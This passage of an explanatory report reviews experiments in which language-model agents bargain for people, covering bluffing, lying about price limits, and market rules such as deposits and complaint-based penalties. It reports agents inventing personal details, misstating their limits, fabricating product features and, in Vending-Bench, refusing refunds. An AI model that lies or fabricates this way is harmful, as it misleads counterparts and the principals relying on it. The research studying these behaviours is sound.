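A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the effect is small, or only that the experiment was too imprecise to detect it. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps distinguish the two. Anthropic reports an estimate and a p-value for aggressive buyers, which are enough to calculate an approximate interval.

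The calculation starts with the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. Under the usual normal approximation, a p-value of 0.778 corresponds to an estimate 0.282 standard errors away from zero. The estimate is $0.56, so:

standard error = $0.56 / 0.282 ≈ $1.99

95% interval = $0.56 ± 1.96 × $1.99 ≈ −$3.3 to +$4.5

Aggressive buyers might therefore have saved about $3 per item or overpaid by more than $4. Having Opus as a buyer's agent saved $2.45, well inside this range. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates that allow a direct comparison between instructions and models.

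| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Approximate 95% interval | Opus instead of Haiku | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price a buyer pays | +$0.56 | −$3.3 to +$4.5 | −$2.45 | −$4.4 to −$0.5 |
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −7.7 to +18.1 points | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |

Anthropic writes that model quality "mattered much more" than instructions. For buyers, the data show that the model affected prices but not that instructions did. However, the data don't rule out that an aggressive instruction saves buyers as much as a better model. The estimated effects of model and instructions on the chance of a sale are similar, and neither is statistically significant.

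The intervals for instructions are wider than those for models because everyone kept the same bargaining instructions in all four markets, so estimating the effect of style meant comparing different people. Many participants had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, which let the researchers compare each person's results under the two models. Running the market four times produced more deals but no additional aggressive participants.

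As in the MIT competition, people who chose different styles may have differed in other ways, which could hide a real gain or loss from aggressive instructions. Claude may also have mislabeled some people, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were and any true effect look smaller. Its labels put everyone who asked for aggression in one category, however aggressive they wanted their agent to be.

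The setting probably favored mild behavior too. The participants were colleagues who had each received $100, many were selling things they wanted to get rid of, and the researchers did not try to make the market especially competitive. Aggressive instructions could matter more when a company's profits depend on the price.

Project Deal's comparison of pushy and friendlier instructions did not cover honesty, and even the friendly agents could say things that were untrue. One agent, negotiating a day out with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving into a new home, though nobody had told it to invent this. The researchers think that Claude was imitating a person chatting online rather than acting as somebody's agent.

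### Project Swap

A second experiment removed the link between the instructions and the people who chose them. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and arranged swaps on an open trading floor.

Participants also ranked ten books by preference. The rankings gave a direct measure of how well an agent had served its principal, which Project Deal lacked. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Because the people and books stayed the same, a difference between the re-runs could not come from tough bargainers owning better books.

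In *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the Swedish journalist Colliander (2026) describes an experiment with 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

If the score depended only on a book's place in its recipient's ranking of ten, from 0 for the last book to 1 for the first, each place would be worth about 0.11. Ruthlessness would then get a person a book ranked about a fifth of a place higher, and the better model would get them one ranked about one place higher.

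According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could get one. An agent that takes its principal's fifth choice instead of the third, for example, may leave a book for someone who would otherwise get nothing. The cooperative agents in the book market did slightly worse, whereas warm agents in the MIT competition helped their counterparts and also earned more for their own side.

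The ruthless agents' small lead may also have depended on having cooperative agents to trade with. When a cooperative agent settles for a less popular book, a better one stays available, and a ruthless agent is likely to go after it. If every agent were ruthless, none would settle for less. Comparing the two halves of a mixed market therefore shows what one person gains by choosing the ruthless instruction, but not how people would fare if everyone chose it.

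The instructions may have mattered so little partly because the agents often did not know what their principals wanted. After the short interview, an agent's ranking of the ten books matched its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If an agent trades one book for another that it ranks higher, then for a typical pair its principal will prefer the old book 39% of the time, and bargaining hard for the new one will not have helped.

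Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about the whole market. It says the market fell short mainly because of what agents did not know about their participants, and less because of how the agents traded. The duplicate snowboard in Project Deal was the same kind of failure. Colliander reports that the researchers suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client and certifying agents, much as stockbrokers must pass licensing exams.

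The sixfold difference between the effects of model and instructions comes from comparing only one pair of models and one pair of instructions. Opus was much more powerful than Haiku, the company's cheapest model, and the cooperative instruction did not ask agents to neglect their own principals. Instructions could matter more than the model if the two models were similar in ability, or if one instruction told agents to give in to every request.

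The book market also had no prices. A ruthless agent could refuse a swap or hold out for a better title, but it could not open with an extreme price or push a buyer to pay $20 more. Project Swap is therefore good evidence that a harsh instruction adds little when agents barter low-value goods, but weaker evidence about haggling over money. Project Deal did have prices, but its estimates of how style affects them are too imprecise to be conclusive.

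### Why people's own prompts may still matter

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, ran an experimental marketplace in which participants wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf, and found that the prompts affected the results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which summarizes the experiment, reports that outcomes varied more between agents than between people negotiating directly, even though having the same few models bargain for everyone might be expected to make outcomes more uniform.

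Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with this work, in which people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies both affected how well their agents did. The two results are less at odds than they first appear, because Imas, Lee and Misra looked at everything that differed between people's prompts, while Anthropic looked only at whether a person had asked for aggression.

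A prompt can include a firm limit, an opening price, a schedule of concessions or an instruction to the agent to work out its alternatives first. Two prompts for tough bargaining can differ on all of these. In the MIT competition, agents running on the same model earned widely different amounts, but the scores for warmth and dominance explained very little of the variation. Prompts can therefore have a large effect on earnings that their general style does not explain.

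The prices in Project Deal fit this explanation. Anthropic attributes the aggressive sellers' higher prices to their asking prices, which is reasonable for a study of style. But the asking price was also part of the person's instructions to the agent, and a specific number may affect the sale price more than an adjective such as "tough".

The interviews may also have narrowed the differences between participants. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone about the same topics, including minimum prices that some people would have forgotten to mention, and the answers went into a system prompt. Participants in the experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra wrote the prompts themselves, so their skill at writing prompts had more influence on the outcome. If this is right, a service that interviews its clients should produce more equal results than one that gives them an empty text box.

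The agents' skills could have had a similar effect. An Opus agent that can already bargain may gain little from a short request to be tough, while a weaker model, or one that has to rely on its prompt as in the MIT competition, may gain more.

Imprecision could also explain part of the disagreement. The interval for aggressive buyers in Project Deal includes effects of several dollars on goods with a median price of $12. Imprecision is a weaker explanation for Project Swap, where the researchers ran the same markets many times and still found only a small difference. But they supplied both instructions, so the experiment did not test how much people's own prompts vary.

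People also want different things from a negotiation, and their prompts reflect those goals as well as any bargaining skill. Someone who mainly wants to clear out a cupboard may tell an agent to take any reasonable offer, and may be happy with the low price that results. The wide spread that Imas, Lee and Misra found could therefore come partly from differences in the participants' goals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* avoids this problem by giving people, language-model agents and statistical models identical preferences, so that differences in their results reflect how they bargain.

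The most likely explanation is that detailed instructions affect an agent's earnings much more than a general request to bargain hard or soft. An experiment could test this by combining the two designs. Researchers would collect people's own prompts, give every agent the same goods and limits, and run each prompt many times on both a weak and a strong model. They could then add or remove only the request to be aggressive and measure how much of the difference in earnings it accounts for.

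## Bluffing about prices and private limits

In Project Deal, an owner's asking price may have mattered more than a request to be tough. A high asking price is a mild bluff, since the owner would accept less. An agent can also lie about its limit, for example by insisting that it can't sell a lamp for less than $80 when its limit is $60. Economic theory explains why traders should ask for more than their limits, but experiments with language-model agents suggest that also lying about those limits earns them little more.

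### Why bluffing should pay

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed the standard model in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A buyer and a seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Each side knows its own reservation price but only the range of possible values for the other's.

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $90 and the seller happens to ask $50. An honest bid of $90 leads to a price of $70. Shading the bid by $1 saves the buyer 50 cents, and the savings grow until the bid reaches $50. At $49 there is no deal, and the buyer misses out on a gain of about $40.

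The buyer can't see the asking price, so it has to weigh the savings against the risk. Suppose the buyer's limit v and the seller's limit c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, give the strategies that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this case:

buyer's bid = 2/3 × v + 1/12

seller's asking price = 2/3 × c + 1/4

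These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by switching while the other stays put. To check this for the buyer, note that the seller's rule spreads asking prices evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it pays half the increase on every deal it would have made anyway, and the number of those deals is proportional to b − 1/4. It also gains a few extra deals, each worth v − b. The best bid balances the two effects:

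v − b = 1/2 × (b − 1/4), which gives b = 2/3 × v + 1/12

On a scale of $0 to $100, a buyer with a limit of $90 would bid about $68. It would close 65% of its negotiations and gain an average of $32.50 per deal, or about $21 per negotiation. If it honestly bid $90, it would close 97.5% but gain an average of only $16.25 per deal, or about $16 per negotiation.

Because both sides shade their offers, they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. They lose 44% of the deals that would have benefited both, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get about 84% of the possible surplus. On the $100 scale, each trader earns an average of $7.03 per meeting, compared with $8.33 if both were honest. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each trader gains by bluffing even though both would earn more if neither did.

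Changing the rules can't fully solve this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the two ranges overlap, no system of voluntary trade can capture every gain without an outside subsidy. In the example above, no bargaining game captures more than 84% of the possible gains. The textbook page *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* gives the intuition. To make honesty worthwhile for both sides, a system has to give the buyer the entire gain from trade and the seller the same amount, which adds up to twice the gain available.

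In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants' bids were broadly consistent with the equilibrium above, and they captured a large part of the gains. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* found that people keep shading their bids even when the rules make honesty the best strategy. In *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, Possajennikov and Saran studied a version in which each side has two possible limits. They found that if some traders always bid their true limit, no equilibrium captures all the gains.

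However, a shaded bid is not a lie, because a buyer who offers $68 makes no claim about what it could afford, and the model includes no messages in which it could make one. An agent that refuses to say anything false can still follow the equilibrium strategy exactly.

### The informed side got less

Miceli-Barone and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh adapted this game for language-model agents. The two sides still named prices simultaneously, but they had up to six rounds and could send a message with each offer. They traded ten cheap goods, such as rice, bananas and soap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. The ranges never overlapped, so a deal could always benefit both sides.

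The researchers tested four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that did not know its counterpart's limit still knew the range it could fall in. Each of five models negotiated against itself 80 times per condition, for a total of 1,600 negotiations.

An agent that knows both sides' limits seems to have a large advantage. An informed seller knows the most the buyer can pay, and it can exaggerate its own costs, which the buyer cannot check. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of the surplus, although the models behind that prediction use somewhat different rules.

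GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts and scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. A 0 meant an outright lie about its limit, a 1 meant misleading claims that stopped short of a lie, and a 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. Higher scores went to agents that were open about their limits. The table shows the results when only one side knew both limits, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

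| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of surplus | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed seller's share of surplus | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 1.09 | 68.2% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 1.04 | 63.6% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 1.20 | 61.8% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 1.13 | 66.6% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.3% | 1.25 | 64.3% | 1.23 |

The uninformed side got the larger share in every case, even though the informed agents were usually misleading. When both agents knew both limits, the split was close to even, with buyers taking between 50% and 56%. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so hard bargaining prevented very few trades.

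GPT-5.2 also scored the uninformed agents' credulity, or how far they accepted claims they couldn't check. A score of 2 meant that an agent evaluated claims critically, and a 4 meant that it trusted them fully, even against its own interest. The averages ranged from 2.25 to 2.69, so the uninformed agents were slightly trusting, but they still got the better price.

Agents that lied in a negotiation sometimes got a good deal. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread but told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". It later claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold at that price, which gave it 74% of the surplus. A GPT-5.2 seller asked $1.65 for some bananas but volunteered its true minimum of $1.20. It sold them for $1.55, which gave it 44% of the surplus. In both negotiations, neither agent knew the other's limit at the start. The models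 and goods differed, so comparing the two sales can't show how much lying gained the first seller.

The honesty scores are approximate. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the study's experiments in almost the same order but identified outright lies more often. For the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, it gave 10% to 25% of informed agents a score of 0, compared with 4% to 7% when GPT-5.2 was the judge. One of the researchers also scored 20 transcripts by hand and was stricter than any of the model judges, so the agents were probably less honest than the table suggests. The shares of surplus are calculated from the prices and don't depend on a judge.

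### How not knowing helped

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to uninformed agents' far more extreme opening offers. About two thirds of uninformed buyers opened below the seller's true minimum, and 71% of uninformed sellers opened above the buyer's true maximum. When both limits were known, only 5% to 7% of opening offers were this extreme.

Suppose the rice buyer would pay up to $2.50 and the seller would accept as little as $1.50. The table applies the average offers across all five models to this case.

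| Who knows both limits | Buyer's opening bid | Seller's opening price | Buyer's last bid | Seller's last price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | $1.62 | $2.38 | $1.98 | $1.95 | $1.97 |
| Seller only | $1.21 | $2.32 | $1.86 | $1.82 | $1.84 |

The buyer raised its bid by 65 cents when it didn't know the seller's limit and by 36 cents when it did. It still paid less when uninformed because it had started so low. The informed seller opened slightly lower against an uninformed buyer than against an informed one, and then conceded more.

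The researchers compare an agent's ignorance to a commitment, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. A buyer that knows the seller's minimum is $1.50 has little reason to offer $1.21, but one that knows only the range might reasonably hope the offer will work, and the seller then has to bargain up from there. The researchers also suggest that knowing a deal was possible led informed agents to settle instead of pressing for more.

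The agents' instructions may have contributed to this. Each agent's prompt described its role, limit and situation but contained no instruction to maximize profit. The rice seller's description mentioned only "a modest profit". An agent prompted this way might use its information to find an acceptable price quickly. But the uninformed agents had the same kind of prompt, so the instructions alone can't explain why they did better.

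Other experiments also show that opening offers influence the final price without any lie. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), sellers opened at either $520 or $550 for a camera, and the higher opening generally led to a higher sale price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found a correlation of 0.911 between the first and final quantities when buyers made the first proposal. That correlation is weaker evidence of anchoring, because a buyer that needs more goods probably asks for more and gets more.

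Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how much the conversation mattered by repeating the experiment with GPT-5.2 without messages, so that agents saw only each other's offers. An uninformed buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals fell from about 68% to 60%, while an uninformed seller's share barely changed, from 57% to 56%. The uninformed side therefore still had an advantage without messages, although the buyers' advantage shrank by about half.

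The results may not apply to other kinds of bargaining. The same model always played both sides, so the outcome could reflect how a model responds to itself. The goods cost only a few dollars, and the agents never met again. The two price ranges met exactly in the middle, which made a compromise easy to find, and the researchers did not test wider or overlapping ranges. An older and smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the pattern, as its sellers got the better price whether or not they were the informed side. However, the researchers found similar results when they tried alternating offers in preliminary tests.

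### When full information prevents deals

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that revealing everyone's limits made markets run less smoothly in simulated auctions with ten recent models. This suggests that informed agents don't always soften.

Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, who could each trade one unit. They all submitted a single price at the same time. The program then paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until the program reached a pair whose bid was below the asking price. In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they also knew everyone's exact limits.

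With exact limits, nine of the ten models realized less of the possible surplus. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and would have realized more than 99% of the surplus if every pair that could benefit had traded. The losses came from the prices that buyers and sellers named. With exact limits, sellers run by every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers run by all but one model bid further below their values.

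Suppose a buyer would pay $80 and a seller would accept $30. If both know this, the buyer may bid $40, hoping the seller will settle for a small profit, while the seller asks $70, hoping the buyer will do the same. They lose a deal worth $50. If they knew only the rankings, neither would know how much the other could concede, and bidding so low or asking so much would look riskier.

This explanation fits the pattern of losses. They were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, which gave agents more to bargain over. Where that gain was small, exact information helped some models complete more trades, probably because it showed that there was little room to push for a better price.

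Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with each other, and exact information reduced the realized surplus in all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Outside auctions, the effect depended more on the model. When two agents swapped several units of two goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%.

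### Why agents conceded in one study and held out in the other

The number of rounds probably explains much of the difference, because agents in the auctions had no second chance. In the Edinburgh experiments, agents that knew both limits also started out greedy. Each side's opening offer claimed 88% of the surplus on average, and two such offers can't produce a deal. Most negotiations would have failed if they had ended there, but the agents had several more chances to back down, and deals took between 2.8 and 4.6 rounds on average.

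Erdogan and colleagues found a similar effect of time when one buyer and one seller took turns. With two messages, one agent could make an offer and the other could accept or reject it. When both limits were known, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals if they went first and 0.4% if they went second. With six messages, their shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. But Grok 4.7 sellers that went first still took 98.7% with six messages.

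The number of rounds also affects how much information helps an agent. An uninformed agent can safely open with an extreme price if it can improve the offer later, but in a one-round auction the same price may lose it the deal. This could explain why, when Erdogan and colleagues gave exact limits to only one side of the auction, that side's share of the realized gains rose for all four models they tested, whereas in the Edinburgh experiments having the information was associated with a smaller share.

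The instructions differed too. Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to maximize their own expected payoff, and in the bargaining game they added that agreement and fairness earned no extra reward. The Edinburgh agents had no such goal. The auctions also used several newer models and involved six traders instead of two, so we can't tell from these two studies how much each difference mattered. A simple test would be to rerun the Edinburgh game twice, once with a single round and once with an explicit instruction to maximize profit.

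### Whether lying itself paid

In the Edinburgh experiments, extreme opening offers explain the uninformed side's advantage better than lies do. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer could not have fooled it by lying about its budget, yet the buyer still took most of the surplus.

The informed agents had a chance to deceive and used it, but they ended up with about a third of the surplus. Their misleading claims may still have helped, because honest agents in the same position might have earned even less. The test without messages is more informative. In completed deals, GPT-5.2's informed sellers took about 32% of the surplus when they could talk and 40% when they could not, so the conversation as a whole hurt them. But removing the messages also silenced the buyers, whose arguments may have lowered the sellers' share.

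Comparing the five models with one another doesn't show whether lying raises earnings, because each model played both sides. Whatever one copy gained the other lost, so a model's average share would be close to half however often it lied. All five earned about the same on average, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was the least honest.

A false claim can also influence a counterpart and still backfire. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer would pay up to 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would be profitable but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably a little above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller again claimed that the offer was below its cost and rejected it, giving up a profit of 3.6.

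*Evolving Deception* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing agents explicitly permitted to deceive with agents whose instructions did not mention deception. In single-turn bidding contests, permission led GPT-5 and other models to deceive more, but they did not win more often. In longer contests, one group of strong models won 66% of the time with permission and 80% without it. The agents deceived to some extent either way, so the comparison shows that extra deception didn't help, but not how a fully honest agent would have done.

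*PieArena*, by contrast, found that agents that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the surplus. A typical difference in lie rates was associated with a gain of about 1.9 percentage points. This is a correlation among completed deals, and models that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways. Lying was often more common in price haggling than in negotiations over several issues (50.4% versus 23.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), probably because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. Prompting agents to deceive also helped them win the conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues studied, but that game had no prices.

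There is little evidence that off-the-shelf agents earned more by lying about their limits, although a small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to make a profit did gain from its messages as a buyer. The evidence is better for extreme opening offers and slow concessions, at least when agents have time to back down. An agent can use both tactics without saying anything false. Researchers could measure what lies add by giving two groups of agents the same schedule of offers and letting only one group make false claims about its limits.

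## Lying about the quality of goods, with and without penalties

A buyer that believes a seller's bluff about the lowest price it will accept may pay more than it had to, but it still gets what it agreed to buy. If the seller claims that a broken lamp works, the buyer pays for a working lamp and finds out only after the sale that it didn't get one.

Lies about quality can also drive out honest sellers, as the economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 using the example of defective used cars, or "lemons". Suppose a sound used bicycle is worth $100 to buyers and a defective one $40, and half the bicycles on sale are defective. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70, the average value. If owners of sound bicycles want at least $80, they stop selling. Only defective bicycles are then left, and the price falls to $40.

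Honest sellers can stay in such a market if they earn at least as much as deceptive sellers. This depends on the market's rules, and researchers have tested several sets of rules on language-model agents.

### Ratings alone

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose how many good and bad items to make and how to advertise them. A good item cost $4 to make and was worth $12 to a buyer, while a bad one cost $2 and was worth $4. The platform set the price at $8 for items advertised as good and $3 for those advertised as bad, so sellers could not compete on price.

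| Item made | Advertised as | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| Bad | Bad | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Bad | Good | $6 | −$4 | $2 |
| Good | Bad | −$1 | $9 | $8 |

Selling a bad item as good earned the seller $2 more than an honest sale of a good one, but it left the buyer $8 worse off. Over a whole round, the incentive to lie was even stronger because bad items were cheaper to make. Each seller had $18 to spend on production, enough for nine bad items or four good ones. Selling nine bad items as good would earn $54, while selling four good ones honestly would earn $16.

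In the first version of the market, the only protection was a public count of each seller's positive and negative ratings, which a seller could reset by re-entering under a new identity. The buyers had plenty of money and bought every item on offer, so a bad rating cost a seller nothing. A seller interested only in profit should therefore have lied about everything.

The agents lied much less than they could have. On average, 45.8 of the 357 sales in each run (about 13%) were deceptive. Together, the sellers earned $1,234 per run, compared with the $5,400 they would have earned by lying at full capacity.

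This restraint is weak evidence of scruples. The sellers were told to maximize profit and allowed to advertise any quality, but they were also told that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some goods might not sell. An agent that believed this had a selfish reason to protect its rating. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputations would disappear, every one chose to switch to low-quality goods, which the question described as the option that would maximize profit. In the runs that included such questions, about 26% of the items listed were deceptive.

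### Deposits on sellers' claims

The second version kept the ratings and let sellers back their claims with a "truth warrant", a refundable deposit of $8 on each item advertised as good. A buyer that received a bad item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. The platform enforces the payment, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller to give a refund, which some agents in Vending-Bench refused to do.

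If p is the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a false claim, the seller's expected profit per sale is:

warranted lie = 6 − 8p

honest sale of a good item = 4

Lying and honesty earn the seller the same amount when buyers challenge a quarter of false claims. If buyers challenge only 10%, the seller earns $5.20 per lie, which is more than honesty earns. If they challenge half, the seller earns $2.00 per lie, and if they challenge all of them, the seller loses $2.00 per lie.

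This threshold compares one lie with one honest sale, but a seller with $18 to spend would compare nine warranted lies with four honest sales. If the deposits don't come out of the production budget, the lies earn 9 × (6 − 8p) and the honest sales earn 16, so honesty earns more only when p exceeds about 53%. A deposit that makes each lie less profitable than an honest sale may therefore be too small to deter lying if lying also lets a seller produce more.

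The table shows the average results per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sales of good items | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest sales of bad items | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| All buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With warrants available, only 3% of sales were deceptive, and buyers' direct losses from deceptive sales fell from $183 to $56. Sellers also earned more, because they made many more good items. The extra honest sales added $594 to their profits, while the drop in deceptive sales cut them by $191.

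However, the penalty seems never to have been applied. In the markets with warrants, sellers made exactly $6 per deceptive sale, and buyers' total gains are consistent with a loss of $4 on each one. These are the amounts when nobody successfully challenges a lie. Either sellers didn't warrant their false claims, or cheated buyers didn't challenge the warranted ones, although a challenge would have earned the buyer a net $7.

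The effective value of p was therefore about zero, far below the threshold of 1/4, so a lie still earned more than an honest sale. Warrants nevertheless made the sellers more honest, probably because their instructions described the warrants and the penalty.

More skeptical buyers would have changed this. Lei and colleagues worked out what would happen if buyers refused any offer on which they expected to lose money. With ratings alone, buyers would distrust every claim of good quality, and only bad items, honestly described, would sell, as in Akerlof's example. Each seller would earn $9 per round. With warrants, buyers would accept only warranted claims of good quality and would challenge every false one. An honest seller could then earn $16 per round from good items, while a seller who lied would sell nothing without a warrant and lose money with one.

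Financial pressure did not clearly make the sellers less honest. Lei and colleagues posted messages to sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. With ratings alone, deceptive sales averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, compared with 45.8 without such messages. The sellers could also talk to one another in these runs, which may have affected their conduct. Warrants cut deceptive sales to zero under the fee message and to 1.0 under the loan message, but made little difference under the price-war message (8.0 versus 9.8). Each condition had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

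### Deposits with human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues had earlier found that staked claims limited deceptive selling in an experiment with 250 people (*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, 2025). A draft paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes an experiment of the same size in enough detail to estimate what honest and cheating sellers earned. The sellers in that experiment were simple programs with fixed strategies, such as always cheating or building a good reputation and then exploiting it.

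In this market, a good item cost $6 to make and a bad one $2. Both sold for $10, or $12 with a warrant, and sellers lost the production cost of anything they didn't sell. The draft's statistical model implies that a seller with neutral ratings sold about 37% of its items in the ratings-only market. In the market with warrants, it sold about 49% of warranted items and 19% of unwarranted ones. The expected profit per item is the price times the chance of a sale, minus the production cost:

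| Market | Honest seller | Cheating seller without a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | −$2.27 | $1.73 |
| Warrants available | −$0.07 (with a warrant) | −$0.15 |

Warrants eliminated the cheating seller's $4 advantage, mainly because human buyers avoided goods without warrants, showing some of the skepticism that the GPT-4o buyers lacked. These estimates are rough and leave out the extra sales that an honest seller gains as good ratings build up.

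Buyers gained less overall in the market with warrants because warranted goods cost 20% more. Some also lost money by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the deposit.

Wang and colleagues' recalculated earnings for their second-hand market suggest that letting buyers inspect goods before paying could have much the same effect as a deposit.

### Penalties based on complaints

Deposits and inspections work only if someone can establish what the seller delivered. An online platform usually can't check whether every jacket is waterproof, and may have to rely on complaints, some of them mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation.

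The researchers built simulated markets from real catalogs covering 3,350 brands. Each merchant agent saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Because the researchers knew all the true attributes, they could measure how many of the claims an agent added were false. They tested two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and two closed ones, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

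Without a penalty, false claims were very effective. When language-model buyers chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with a single invented feature, every model picked the false listing at least 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash picked it at least 95% of the time. An honest merchant competing directly with a dishonest one would therefore lose most of its sales.

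Telling merchants to include only genuine attributes did little to stop fabrication, and rates stayed between 63% and 80% under competitive pressure. The prompts that created the pressure may have weakened this instruction, since one made beating competitors the agent's "ONLY objective" and another told it to ignore generic disclaimers.

The simplest penalty lowers a seller's rating in proportion to its complaints, but this also punishes honest sellers for mistaken ones. Yang and colleagues therefore ignored complaints up to a set allowance. They also made the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, on the assumption that buyers who trust a seller are less likely to notice and report a false claim. They call the result CARP, and its formula is:

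loss of rating = c × (1 + 3.6 × r) × (D − 0.075), or zero if D is below 0.075

Here r is the seller's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, D is its complaint rate, and c scales the penalty. An honest seller with complaints on 5% of its sales loses nothing. At a complaint rate of 20%, a seller with a perfect rating loses 0.575c, and one with a rating of 0.5 loses 0.35c.

The platform can set the allowance without knowing which claims are true. If many sellers are nearly honest, their complaint rates will cluster near the rate of mistaken complaints, and the platform can set the allowance slightly above that cluster. The platform can't observe how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers, so the figure of 3.6 depends on the researchers' assumptions.

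Under CARP, honest sellers lost no sales to mistaken complaints. They lost 9% of their sales under a strong flat penalty, about 4% under each of three established methods of scoring complaints, and 11% under CARP without its allowance. These figures don't show whether an honest seller earns as much as a dishonest rival.

The penalty alone barely changed the merchants' conduct. They fabricated much less only when the system also sent them a note after their rating fell. The note said that a change in their last listing was hurting them and told them to reverse it. Merchants often went back to fabricating after receiving this note, so a later version also told them not to repeat the change once their rating recovered. With the later version, fabrication settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. The reductions were smaller for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had fabricated less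 to begin with.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since merchants lied when it was free and stopped when it cost them sales. A general reminder to review their work, sent at the same times, had no effect. But the note that worked told merchants what to do, while the reminder did not mention removing anything, so the merchants may simply have been following an instruction. Sending the same note to merchants that had lost no sales would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

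Under CARP, a careful liar can also do slightly better than a fully honest seller, because a seller escapes punishment if it fabricates rarely enough to keep complaints against it within the allowance. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a liar would mislead about 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The models they tested failed to stay just under the limit when told to. They fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims, and their ratings collapsed.

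### Services that buyers can't judge

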